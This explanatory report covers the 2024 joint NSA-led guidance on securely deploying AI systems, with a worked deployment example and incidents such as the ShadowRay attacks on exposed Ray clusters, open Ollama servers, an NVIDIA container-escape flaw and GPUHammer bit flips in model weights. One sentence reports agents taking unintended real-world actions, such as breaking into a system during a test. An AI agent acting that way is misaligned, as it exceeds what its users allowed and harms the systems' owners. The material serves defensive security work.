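# Deploying AI Systems Securely: the 2024 joint guidance for organizations that run AI built by others

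## What the 2024 guidance is and whom it addresses

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is an eleven-page security guide for organizations that run artificial intelligence systems built by others. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and also works on cybersecurity, published version 1.0 on 15 April 2024 with six partners. Two of them, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), are also American. The other four are the government cyber security centres of the remaining members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: Australia, Canada, New Zealand (NCSC-NZ) and the United Kingdom (NCSC-UK).

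The Artificial Intelligence Security Center led the work within the NSA. The agency founded the center in September 2023, when US defence and intelligence bodies were acquiring and building more AI, as the Associated Press reported in *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). Its staff look for weaknesses in AI systems, work with companies, universities and selected foreign partners, and write advice. The 2024 guidance was the center's first release. In the accompanying press release, the NSA (2024) announced plans for a series on further subjects, including data security, model testing and incident response.

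### The three goals

The agencies want to improve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, and they want organizations to address known vulnerabilities in them. They also want to provide methods for protecting AI systems and related data and services from malicious activity, and for detecting and responding to it.

Security engineers usually classify what can go wrong with a computer system by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read information. An AI model can breach confidentiality without any break-in, because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. In November 2023, researchers published a way to make ChatGPT reveal memorised text that included personal information, a case the Australian Cyber Security Centre describes in *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*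 (2024).

Integrity means that nobody has altered the data or the system without permission, so the system works as its owner intends. The usual AI example is data poisoning, in which an attacker slips doctored examples into a model's training data so that the model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. If an attacker floods a hospital's X-ray model with junk requests until radiologists can get no answer, availability has failed, even though no data have leaked and the model is unchanged.

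The second goal covers only known vulnerabilities, which are flaws that somebody has found and reported. An organization can check its own systems for these flaws, and a repair is often available. The agencies write that AI security is changing quickly, and that organizations will have to update their systems as researchers discover new weaknesses.

The guidance deals with security in the narrow sense. It mostly leaves aside whether a model treats people fairly or gives bad advice to an honest user, although the agencies ask for accuracy tests when an organization changes its model.

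### Legal standing, sources and later versions

The 2024 guidance is voluntary and contains no penalties, deadlines or certification scheme. The agencies offer it "as is", without warranty, and tell readers to adapt the measures to their own uses and threats. In its announcement, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, CISA only "encourages" organizations to review the advice and apply it where it fits. Many of the measures carry a reference number from the Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPGs), a list of baseline practices that CISA and the US standards institute, NIST, recommend to every organization. Any binding duties on a defence supplier come from procurement law and its contracts.

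The 2024 guidance expands on the sections about secure deployment and about secure operation and maintenance in NCSC-UK's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which agencies from 18 countries issued in 2023. It also includes measures from *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, the Australian-led guide of January 2024.

Version 1.0 still appears to be the only version. New Zealand's page for the document, NCSC-NZ's *Deploying artificial intelligence (AI) systems securely* (2024), still had the April 2024 text in July 2026. Later guidance on AI supply chains from the NSA and its allies lists the document as a related resource, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*. The agencies have also written new guidance on related subjects. The NSA's list of press releases includes guidance on AI data security from May 2025 and on AI in operational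 technology (the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power plants) from December 2025.

Two more followed in 2026. In April, the NSA (2026) joined Australia's centre in publishing a guide to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take actions with little step-by-step human direction. In October, the NSA (2026) and others published practices for incidents in which agents take significant real-world actions that their users never intended, such as breaking into a system during a test. The 2024 guidance, by contrast, was written with human attackers in mind.

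The October release came from the newly renamed Super Intelligence Security Center. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* The order uses the existing statutory definition of AI for the new term, Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, so the center's field has not changed. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page describes the task as protecting such systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". Learning or doing the wrong thing is a failure of integrity, while revealing it is a failure of confidentiality.

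### Which organizations it covers

According to its 2024 press release, the NSA wrote the guidance mainly for owners of National Security Systems and for the Defense Industrial Base. National Security Systems are roughly the US government systems that handle classified information or serve military and intelligence work. The Defense Industrial Base consists of the companies that supply the US military. The NSA says the advice is also useful to anyone who brings AI into a managed environment.

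The 2024 guidance covers systems based on machine learning, meaning software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Examples include chatbots, fraud detectors and image classifiers. The guidance applies when one entity, the developer, has designed and trained the system and another organization runs it, either on its own premises or in a private cloud, which is a pool of computing resources that serves a single organization. The agencies write that the advice is most applicable in "high-threat, high-value environments". They don't define that phrase, but a weapons maker that foreign spies already target is an obvious case.

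*Deploying AI Systems Securely* states that its practices do not apply to organizations that only use AI systems deployed by others.

Suppose an engineering firm installs an open-weight model, one whose trained files anyone may download, on its own servers so that staff can ask questions about technical drawings. This firm is a deploying organization. Its people decide who can reach the server, install the patches, keep the logs and guard the files, and nobody else will make up for it if they do this work badly. A second firm buys access to a chatbot that runs in a vendor's data centre. It never holds the model's files and cannot inspect the machines that run them. It can decide little more than which employees get accounts, what they may type in and what contract to sign, so it could not carry out most of the 2024 guidance.

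The second firm can turn to *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote for users of both self-hosted and third-party systems. It includes questions that suit a customer, such as whether the vendor will retrain its model on what employees type and what happens to the firm's data when the contract ends. A company that builds its own product on somebody else's hosted model can turn to the 2023 guidelines, which NCSC-UK and its partners wrote for such companies, among others.

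Some cases fall in between, such as a firm that installs a downloaded model on rented public-cloud machines. The firm is deploying the system itself, so the exclusion does not apply, but the system is neither on premises nor in a private cloud. The document is not quite consistent about such cases. Its executive summary lists on-premises, cloud and hybrid infrastructure, and one of its measures refers readers to separate NSA advice for cloud deployments. The sensible reading is that the firm should carry out the measures within its control and get assurances from the cloud company about the rest, such as the physical security of the machines.

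Even a firm clearly within the guidance's scope is in a difficult position, because it controls the machines but did not make the model. In the 2023 guidelines, NCSC-UK and its partners say that organizations using an outside AI component usually lack the visibility or expertise to assess its risks fully. They conclude that the supplier should take responsibility for security further down the supply chain, but the deploying organization is still exposed to any risks the supplier does not address.

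### The parts of a deployed system

The first engineering firm mainly downloads a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A large model has billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware without asking the developer, and the agencies call them "the essence of the AI system". Producing them takes a great deal of computing, data collection and algorithmic work. The original files of an open-weight model are already public, so a thief who copies them takes nothing secret. But once the firm fine-tunes the model, training it further on its own drawings, the new weights exist nowhere else and may carry traces of those drawings.

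A model's weights can't be used without software that loads them and answers requests. This software is called an inference server, and "inference" means running a trained model, as opposed to training it. The agencies do not use the term "inference server" in the 2024 guidance, but the server is a central part of what they mean by the environment that runs the model. Other programs send requests to the server through an application programming interface (API). An engineer at the firm may see only a chat window, but the window sends each question through the API and displays the response. If the API does not check who is sending a request, anyone who can reach it over the network can use the model.

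Firms often run an inference server inside a container or a virtual machine so that a problem inside it does not spread. A container is a packaged program that the operating system keeps apart from other programs. All the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, disks and devices. An intruder who finds a flaw in the kernel may therefore get out of a container onto the host machine, and from there into its other containers. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system and kernel. It is usually the stronger barrier, because an intruder must also defeat the software that runs the simulation, but it uses more memory and takes longer to start. The agencies accept either, provided that the organization hardens it by removing unneeded components and locking down the settings.

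The firm will also want to encrypt the weights on its disks. It can keep the key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without revealing them. A thief who copies the encrypted disk then does not get the key. But the inference server normally needs the weights in readable form while it works, so an HSM does little against an intruder who already controls the running server.

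Zero trust is a way of designing systems with that intruder in mind. The system checks every request, wherever it comes from, and gives each person or program only the access that the task needs. Under older designs, a firm defended the edge of its network and largely trusted whatever was inside. The agencies ask for a mindset that "assumes a breach is inevitable or has already occurred". At the engineering firm, an employee in the office would have to prove their identity to the model's server just as someone connecting from abroad would, and the server could open the archive of drawings only if its work required it.

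## What the document tells an organization to do

The NSA and its partners divide the 2024 guidance into three parts with fifteen sub-headings. The first covers the computers and networks around the AI system, the second the system itself, and the third its day-to-day operation.

| Part | Sub-heading | What the agencies ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the deployment environment | Manage deployment environment governance | Settle responsibilities, acceptable risks and contract terms; get a threat model |
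| | Ensure a robust deployment environment architecture | Protect the boundary between the AI system and other IT; list trusted data sources |
| | Harden deployment environment configurations | Isolate the model, install patches, encrypt sensitive files, require strong logins |
| | Protect deployment networks from threats | Assume an intruder is inside; be able to detect and cut off attackers |
| Continuously protect the AI system | Validate the AI system before and during use | Check the origin of files, inspect and test models, keep a way back to an earlier version |
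| | Secure exposed APIs | Check who is sending each request and screen what they send |
| | Actively monitor model behavior | Log inputs, outputs and errors; watch for tampering and attempts to extract data |
| | Protect model weights | Store the weights in isolation and limit what interfaces reveal |
| Secure AI operation and maintenance | Enforce strict access controls | Admit only authorized people and separate users from administrators |
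| | Ensure user awareness and training | Teach staff about passwords, phishing and data handling |
| | Conduct audits and penetration testing | Have outside experts attack the finished system before it goes into use |
| | Implement robust logging and monitoring | Look for abnormal behaviour and alert administrators |
| | Update and patch regularly | Repeat the full evaluation before switching to a new model version |
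| | Prepare for high availability and disaster recovery | Keep backups that nobody can change |
| | Plan secure delete capabilities | Delete models and keys without leaving remnants |

The sub-heading on validation has eight measures, while the last three sub-headings have one each. Some sub-headings are broader than the text under them. For example, the only measure under high availability and disaster recovery is about backups, with nothing on spare servers. Logging and access control both come up in more than one part, so a team has to read the whole document to find all its duties on either subject.

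### The CPG numbers in brackets

Each bracketed code refers to one goal in CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPGs)*. For each goal, CISA gives a desired outcome, the attacks the goal addresses and a recommended action. The goals are voluntary, and their intended users include defence contractors, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure*.

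The agencies want the person accountable for an organization's cybersecurity to also be accountable for the security of the AI system. They cite CISA's goal 1.B, whose outcome is that "a single leader is responsible and accountable for cybersecurity within an organization". CISA recommends naming a role or job title for this. Its goal doesn't mention AI, so the agencies are extending it.

In goal 2.R, CISA recommends that organizations back up all systems necessary for operations at least once a year, store the copies separately and test them yearly. The agencies cite this goal beside a stricter measure, that nobody should be able to change the backups, so a firm could meet the goal without meeting the measure. Some other goals are less closely related to the measures they are cited for. For example, the agencies cite goal 2.E for running models inside hardened containers, but 2.E is about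 giving administrators a separate account for everyday work.

None of the fifteen goal codes in the 2024 guidance match the current edition of CISA's *Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals* (version 2.0, December 2025). Ten of the codes no longer exist, and the other five now belong to different goals. For example, 2.E now covers documenting the layout of a network. The new edition includes a conversion table, in which 1.B has become part of 1.A and 2.R has become 3.O.

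In the new 1.A, CISA asks organizations to document and distribute security roles, and no longer asks for a single leader. The new backup goal is more demanding than the old one because it includes keeping offline copies and checking each backup's integrity before restoring from it, but it still does not require immutable storage.

### Responsibility, risk and boundaries

Deploying AI Systems Securely recommends that one person be accountable for both AI security and general security. It doesn't explain why, but splitting the responsibility could leave a system unprotected. For example, a data science team may buy its own server and assume that the IT department is patching it, when the IT department doesn't know the server exists. For the same reason, a department outside IT that wants to run an AI system should work with the IT staff to decide where the system will run and confirm that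 the environment meets the organization's standards.

The NSA and its partners want the organization to identify each stakeholder's role and how that person will be held accountable for it, especially where different people manage the AI system and the IT environment around it. They also want a "collaborative culture" in which data scientists, infrastructure staff and security staff can voice concerns. Whether an organization has such a culture is hard to check. For a similar rift between office IT and industrial control staff, CISA's older goals recommended a more concrete step, holding at least one "pizza party" or equivalent a year.

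The organization must also compare the system's risks with its risk tolerance, the amount of risk its leaders are willing to bear. The agencies want this done both for the organization as a whole and for the particular IT environment. A tool that is harmless on an isolated test machine may be unacceptable on the network that holds customer files. The organization then documents the threats, their possible effects and its risk acceptance, which is its decision to live with a risk instead of reducing it further. Because that decision must be written down, somebody with authority has to make it, and their successors can see why they did.

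The agencies want the organization to find its existing security boundaries and work out where the AI system fits within them. A security boundary separates areas with different access rules, such as a public website and a payroll database. An AI system can easily weaken these boundaries. For example, if a company copies documents from several departments into one searchable collection, an employee may get answers from files they couldn't open directly.

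### What a threat model contains

The agencies tell organizations deploying an AI system to require a threat model from its primary developer. A threat model describes how someone could attack the system and what the defenders can do about it. The agencies don't describe its contents, but engineers usually list what is worth protecting, who might attack it, how the attackers could get in, what damage they could do and which defences already exist.

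The 2023 guidelines, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) also published, add points specific to AI. The assessment should cover the effects on users, organizations and wider society if an AI component is compromised or behaves unexpectedly. It should also consider the data in the system, because sensitive data make it a more attractive target. The UK government commissioned Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* to accompany its voluntary code. The guide suggests that providers of large language models draw on two public catalogues of attack techniques from the research organization MITRE: ATT&CK, for attacks on ordinary computer systems, and ATLAS, for attacks on AI.

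For each threat in the threat model, a deployment team can ask whether the attack is possible in its own environment, which existing defence would stop it and who will close any gap. The team then adds any remaining risks to the record of accepted risks. The agencies also want the team to use the threat model to look for blind spots, such as weak control over who can access the model weights.

The developer knows how it trained the model and where the model tends to fail, but it knows nothing about the customer's network, so its threat model can only be a starting point. An organization that deploys an open-weight model may not get even that, because it downloaded the files under a public licence and has no contract through which to "require" one. The agencies do not discuss this case. The organization can read the model card, where developers usually describe a model's intended uses and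 limits, and write the threat model itself. For open-access models, Sotiropoulos recommends a lightweight threat model based on ATLAS or on the OWASP AI Exchange, a free collection of AI threats and defences.

### Contracts and training

The agencies ask organizations only to "consider" the security requirements of the deployment environment when they draw up contracts for AI products or services. They are slightly more specific about third-party data, citing two of CISA's earlier goals. Those goals call for contracts that require suppliers to notify the customer of security incidents and confirmed vulnerabilities within a time the customer sets according to the risk.

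The 2023 guidelines from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners expected more of suppliers, and a customer can draw contract terms from them. Under those guidelines, suppliers should tell customers about risks they could not remove, explain how to use the component securely and provide good audit logs at no extra charge. If a supplier cannot meet the customer's standards, the customer should follow its existing risk policies and be ready to switch critical systems to an alternative.

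The training measure covers users, administrators and developers. It lists strong passwords, phishing and secure data handling, which are topics any office worker needs. It includes nothing about the particular weaknesses of AI systems, although the 2023 guidelines call for such training. This gap matters because a technician who can spot a phishing email may still paste a confidential report into a chatbot, or trust an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document. Sotiropoulos suggests a template for reporting chatbot problems, such as leaks of sensitive data, and a dedicated channel where staff can raise them.

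### Immutable backups and irretrievable deletion

The NSA and its partners want a backup system in which every object, "especially log data", is immutable, meaning nobody can change it once it is stored. Intruders often erase logs to hide what they did, and ransomware attackers try to destroy backups. An immutable copy should survive even if the attacker has an administrator's password.

The agencies also want "autonomous and irretrievable deletion" of components such as models and cryptographic keys, without remnants, at the end of any process that exposes them. "Autonomous" presumably means that software deletes them without anyone having to remember to do it. For this measure, the agencies cite NCSC-UK's *Principles for the security of machine learning*, which advises organizations to dispose of a model as carefully as they would its training data, because the model can reveal some of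 that data.

The guidance's call for immutable backups of logs is in tension with its call for deletion "without any retention". The agencies want logs to include the system's inputs and outputs, so if an employee types a secret paragraph into the system, both the log and its backup will contain it. The organization can delete the model and the original document, but not the backup copy. The agencies also tell organizations to archive an encrypted copy of every model release in a tamper-proof place, which creates a similar tension. They don't explain how to reconcile these measures.

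Retention rules, which set how long an organization keeps each kind of record before deleting it, can resolve most of the conflict. NCSC-UK advises organizations to consider how long after acting on a model's output they might have to explain or defend the action, and whether the logs would be enough for that or they would need the weights or the training data. Organizations should record the answers in the model's documentation from the start.

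An organization can then build the rules into its storage. For critical systems with compliance duties, Sotiropoulos recommends write-once storage for logs. The owner can commonly set an expiry date, before which nobody can alter or delete a record and after which software can remove it. An organization might keep login records for several years, because they reveal little, but keep the full text of questions and answers for only 90 days.

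An organization that may need to delete records early can encrypt each batch under a separate key. Destroying the key then makes every copy of that batch unreadable, including the copies in immutable backups. This is called cryptographic erase, and NCSC's *AI Data Security*, a later piece of joint guidance, lists it alongside block erase and overwriting. The method works only if no copy of the key survives, so the keys must not be stored in the same immutable backup.

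### A defence supplier from contract to retirement

A hypothetical company of 300 people repairs military helicopters, and its technicians lose hours searching 40,000 pages of maintenance manuals. The maintenance department wants to install an open-weight model on the company's own server. A technician would type a question, a search program would find the relevant pages, and the model would write an answer with page references.

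The company starts with governance. The maintenance department is outside IT, so it brings in the IT staff to choose the server and check it against company standards. The head of cybersecurity also becomes accountable for the new system. The company writes down two main risks: a wrong torque figure could damage an aircraft, and leaked manuals could help an enemy. It accepts that the model will sometimes be wrong, as long as technicians check every figure against the manual page. It does not allow any connection between the server and the internet.

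The company has no contract with the model's developer, but it hires a contractor to install and maintain the system. The agencies set no terms for this contract, so the company has to decide them itself. It requires the contractor to report security incidents within 24 hours and vulnerabilities within five days. The contractor must also write a threat model for the complete system and delete its copies of the manuals when the contract ends.

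The manuals are in separate folders for each aircraft, and technicians can open only the folders for aircraft they work on. The threat model shows that the search program would bypass these restrictions, because it would put all the pages into one index and let anyone get answers from any manual. The guidance covers this problem in its architecture measures on boundaries. The contractor therefore builds a separate index for each aircraft and checks the technician's permissions before each search.

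*Deploying AI Systems Securely* tells an organization to inspect the model files on an isolated machine before they reach the company network. Staff should then harden the server and restrict access to it. Outside testers should try to break into the finished system. Before the launch, technicians should learn how to check the system's answers, what not to type into it and where to report odd behaviour.

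In the second year, the contractor reports that someone has stolen one of its laptops. The notice clause gives the company time to block the contractor's account and check the immutable logs for misuse. Later that year, a better version of the model comes out. The agencies want a full evaluation before the switch, with results "within acceptable limits", but they don't define those limits. The company writes 200 test questions and requires the new version to answer at least as many correctly as the old one.

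After five years the company replaces the system. It deletes the weights it had fine-tuned on the manuals, along with the search indexes and encryption keys. The full text of questions and answers has already expired. The company keeps a short record of which manual pages the system showed for each repair, for as long as it might have to explain the repair to its customer.

### How well the text works as an instruction

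The NSA and its partners do not rank the measures by cost or say which to carry out first, so the helicopter company had to make many decisions that stricter guidance would have settled. Their conclusion lists eight "particularly important" measures, but these are broad enough to cover much of the document. They include hardening the environment and enforcing access controls, but not backups, deletion or staff training.

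The agencies do not separate basic measures from advanced ones, and they recommend zero trust as firmly as patching. CISA left zero trust out of its performance goals because many small organizations would struggle with it before they had the basics in place. A small supplier that read only the 2024 guidance could spend its budget on advanced measures first.

CISA's current goals can fill part of this gap because they include ratings for cost, impact and ease. CISA rates giving each account only the access it needs as low in cost, high in impact and simple, which means it takes a few months and little expertise. Dividing a network into segments also rates high in impact, but CISA classes it as complex and puts its cost at more than 15 percent of an annual security budget. The ratings are for ordinary IT, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of protecting an AI system.

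The document qualifies many measures with phrases such as "as feasible" or "if possible", and it gives no figures for how often to test or how quickly to patch. Two companies could therefore both truthfully say that they follow it while one does far less than the other. There is also no certification scheme, so an organization has no way to show that it complies.

There is a good case for writing it this way. The readers range from intelligence services to small parts makers, and the agencies acknowledge that not every measure will suit all of them. A fixed rule would be too weak for some readers and impossible for others to follow. It would also go out of date quickly because the field changes so fast. Even the references to CISA's goals, which cover ordinary security, were out of date within 20 months.

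That defence is stronger for the missing thresholds than for the missing priorities, because the agencies could have marked a dozen measures as the place to start without making them mandatory. The document is a useful list of topics for a team that already has security expertise, but it is a poor standard for a customer to hold a supplier to.

Other bodies have since written firmer texts. The European standards organization ETSI based *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) on the UK's voluntary code, and ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents it as a set of minimum requirements for everyone in the AI supply chain. The UK Government had already added an end-of-life principle to that code, which covers the transfer of a model or its training data to a new owner. The 2024 guidance does not address such transfers. Sotiropoulos left proof of compliance out of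 the guide to the UK code because standards bodies have their own process for writing conformity tests.

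## Exposed AI servers and a container escape

Ray is free software that divides AI work among many machines. A large model may not fit in one computer's memory, so companies link dozens or thousands of machines into a cluster. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among the software's users. In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that intruders had taken over thousands of Ray servers that were open to the internet. Oligo named the attacks ShadowRay and called them the first known case of attackers exploiting flaws in modern AI infrastructure.

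### How the Ray attacks worked

Ray is designed to run jobs on a cluster of machines. An engineer can submit any program or system command as a job, through a web dashboard or the API behind it. Until late 2025, Ray had no way to check who had sent a job, so anyone who could reach the dashboard over the network could run commands on the machines. In many clusters, those commands ran with full administrator rights.

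An outsider can reach the dashboard only if the machine accepts outside connections. Oligo found that many ready-made setup files made the dashboard listen on every network the machine was connected to. Ray's own guide to one common installation method encouraged the same setting. On a rented cloud machine without a firewall, this setting can open the dashboard to the internet.

Most of the clusters Oligo identified were already running the attackers' cryptocurrency miners or remote-control programs. Mining on someone else's cluster is profitable because graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, are expensive to rent. Oligo also found that the intruders could reach far more valuable things: database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Slack accounts. Job histories on some machines showed that attackers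 had copied scrambled user passwords. For most of the other secrets, Oligo could show only that the attackers could have taken them.

Oligo Security found hundreds of compromised clusters, some of which attackers had controlled for at least seven months. The earliest trace dated from 5 September 2023, almost three months before the flaw became public. Oligo also estimated that the affected machines and computing power could be worth almost a billion dollars, but this figure is the value of equipment attackers might have controlled, not the victims' losses.

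*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) described a second, more capable campaign by different attackers, in which hijacked clusters searched the internet for other open dashboards and infected them. The malware used only about 60 percent of a cluster's processors so that the owner would not notice. It also hid its use of the GPUs, so Ray's dashboard showed them as idle while they were mining. One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. In another case, a server gave access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. Oligo got the attackers' account removed from GitLab, a site for sharing code, but they reappeared on GitHub within days. After GitHub blocked them, they had a new account within two hours.

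### The maker's reply

Researchers had reported the missing check to Anyscale in 2023, and it was added to the public list of known software flaws as CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale replied in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that the missing check was "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". Ray is meant to run any code that its users send, so anyone who can reach the dashboard can already run code there without breaking in. The security boundary lies outside Ray, so owners have to keep untrusted machines away from the cluster. Anyscale had left out a login because it feared that users would rely on it and neglect their networks. It accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login later.

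The public list marks the flaw as disputed, and many scanning tools skip disputed entries, so a security team could scan its systems, get a clean result and still have an open cluster. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in Google's database of flaws in open-source software, was still marked as disputed in August 2026.

Anyscale was right that a login alone would not make Ray safe to put on the internet. Ray's *Security* page explains that a cluster does not separate one developer's jobs from another's, so anyone who gets in can interfere with everything on it. But the company's argument assumes users know they must restrict access to the cluster themselves, and some of Ray's own setup instructions encouraged them to expose the dashboard. The argument is also hard to reconcile with zero trust, because a Ray cluster without a login runs commands from any intruder already inside the network.

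The promised login took two years to arrive. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) announced that Ray could now require a token, a secret that every machine and user of the cluster must present. The announcement called the feature "opt-out", but it was off unless the user turned it on. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, recorded that default as a separate flaw with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. According to its current documentation, Ray turns tokens on by default for clusters on a single machine from version 2.59 and for all clusters from version 2.61. Older installations stay open until somebody upgrades them or changes the setting. The tokens never expire, and they cross the network in readable form unless the operator adds encryption.

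In August 2026, a second Ray flaw showed that an attack can come from inside a trusted network. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that if a developer running Ray on a laptop visited a malicious web page, the page could run commands on that laptop. The page reached Ray through the developer's browser, so the request came from inside the network and a firewall at the edge would not have blocked it. A token would have stopped the attack, because the page could not read or guess it. Anyscale had fixed the flaw in November 2025, but attackers were still finding older versions. CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch Ray or stop running it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*.

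### Counting the open servers

In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz reported more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first attacks. They had confirmed only a portion of these servers as vulnerable or compromised, and some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers.

The earlier figure is uncertain too. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted only 315 affected hosts in the same week of March 2024 that Oligo's "thousands" were in the news (*Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022*, 2024). Both figures could be right if each cluster exposes only one dashboard, since 315 clusters could contain thousands of machines.

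Researchers have more often counted exposed copies of Ollama, a popular inference server for running open-weight models on your own computer. It normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the network, and it has no built-in login.

A scanning service counts such servers by trying to connect to a very large number of internet addresses. Each kind of server usually listens on its own numbered port and identifies itself in its reply. The service stores the replies in an index that anyone can search. Cisco searched one such index, Shodan, for Ollama servers and sent each one a simple question, such as a sum. A correct answer meant strangers could use the model. In 2025, Cisco found 1,139 open servers, of which 214 had a model ready to answer.

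Later counts were much higher, but they measured different things. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 and researched with Censys, reported the largest, 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. This total includes every host seen at any time in 293 days. The researchers saw 36 percent of the hosts only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. One computer may also appear as several hosts, because many home internet connections change their address.

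Counts over a short period are closer to the size of that core. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reported 12,269 servers without a login in February. In April, *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, from the security blog insecurestack, repeated Cisco's search and found over 25,000. Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama in the meantime, so part of the increase may not be real. The rest is probably growth, but nobody has separated the two.

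Scans miss some servers and reveal little about the ones they find. A server on an unusual port, or behind another program that hides its name, may not appear at all. For servers that do appear, anyone can usually read the names and sizes of the installed models, but not what the models learned or which documents they can open. A student's weekend project and a server that processes a bank's customer records can look identical from outside. SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16 to 19 percent of its hosts, so there is often no identifiable owner to warn.

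Some of the findings do suggest real danger. Almost half of the hosts in the SentinelLABS count advertised that their models could use tools, such as running code or calling other programs. LeakIX saw what appeared to be companies' own fine-tuned models, which a stranger could copy, possibly without the owner ever noticing. It also estimated that about 1,000 of its servers still had a flaw from 2024 that lets an outsider take control of the server. insecurestack confirmed, on the author's own server, that a stranger could delete a model without a password. Deleting or altering a model can disrupt the owner's work immediately.

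Ollama's maintainers take much the same position as Anyscale once did. Since 2023, users have repeatedly asked for a login, and some have submitted working code for one. The maintainers have refused, and recommend putting a separate program, called a proxy, in front of Ollama to check passwords. LeakIX replies that a proxy works but that most people who follow a quick-start guide will never install one. It compares Ollama with the database MongoDB, which once had similarly open defaults. In January 2017, attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms, and MongoDB's makers later changed the defaults. This history supports LeakIX's argument. Meanwhile, organizations that deploy Ollama have to treat the proxy as part of the installation.

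### The flaw in NVIDIA's container software

In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which lets programs inside a container use an NVIDIA GPU. The flaw had a severity score of 9.0 out of 10 and could affect even an organization with a well-configured network. An attacker could exploit it with a malicious container image, the package from which a container starts. If someone ran that image with GPU support, the attacker could take full control of the host machine.

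A container can normally access only its own files and a few harmless devices, but an AI model also needs the GPU. While the container is starting, the toolkit makes the GPU visible inside it and adds the driver files that programs need to use it. This requires administrator rights on the host, so the toolkit uses those rights while working on a container that a stranger may have built. In this case, the toolkit accepted some settings from the container image, and harmful settings could make it run an attacker's code with the host's rights.

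NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and gave users who could not upgrade a way to switch off the affected step. Some risk of escape remains because all the containers that use the card still rely on the same GPU driver, a large and complicated program that runs partly in the host's kernel. A flaw in that driver could give an intruder another way out of a container.

A virtual machine adds a second barrier between a container and the host. The host can give the virtual machine a whole graphics card, so that the driver and the toolkit run inside the virtual machine. An intruder who escapes from a container must still break out of the virtual machine to reach the host. But if the model, the documents and the passwords are all in that virtual machine, the intruder gets them all. While one virtual machine has the whole card, others can't use it, although some cards can be divided.

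The companies most at risk were cloud providers that ran containers from many customers on the same machines, because any customer could supply a malicious image. The helicopter repair company from the earlier example runs only images that its contractor has prepared, so an attacker would first have to get the contractor to use a malicious image, perhaps by publishing it under a trustworthy name. A patched container may be enough for the repair company, but a cloud provider also needs the second layer of isolation.

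### Flipped bits in GPU memory

Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program reads one row repeatedly and very quickly, charge can leak from the row beside it until a 1 becomes a 0 or the reverse. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets an attacker change data without permission. Researchers had known about it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade, but nobody had shown it on a separate graphics card.

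In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) attacked four sections of memory on an NVIDIA A6000, a 48-gigabyte workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, and flipped eight bits. The same method flipped none on two other NVIDIA cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

Eight bits out of 48 gigabytes sounds harmless, but some bits matter far more than others. The models in the experiment stored each weight in 16 bits. One bit gives the sign, five give the exponent, which sets the size of the number, and ten give its digits. The number is roughly

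value = ± 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + digits / 1024)

The highest exponent bit is worth 16, so changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311. The model then uses this number in its calculations, where it far outweighs the others. Lin and colleagues tried this on five image-recognition models, and a single flipped bit reduced their accuracy by 56 to 80 percent.

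The attacker in this experiment could run programs on the same GPU as the victim, which can happen when a cloud company lets several customers take turns on one GPU. Sending questions to a chatbot would not be enough. The attacker also had to get the victim's weights into one of the few weak spots in the GPU's memory, and the memory's error correction had to be off.

Error-correcting memory stores check bits alongside the data so the hardware can find and repair errors. On the A6000, it uses about two bytes for every 32 bytes of data, which is 6.25 percent, or 3 of the 48 gigabytes. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports a slowdown of up to 10 percent and that two cloud providers rented out these cards with the protection off by default. NVIDIA recommended turning it on, which was enough to stop every attack on these cards known at the time.

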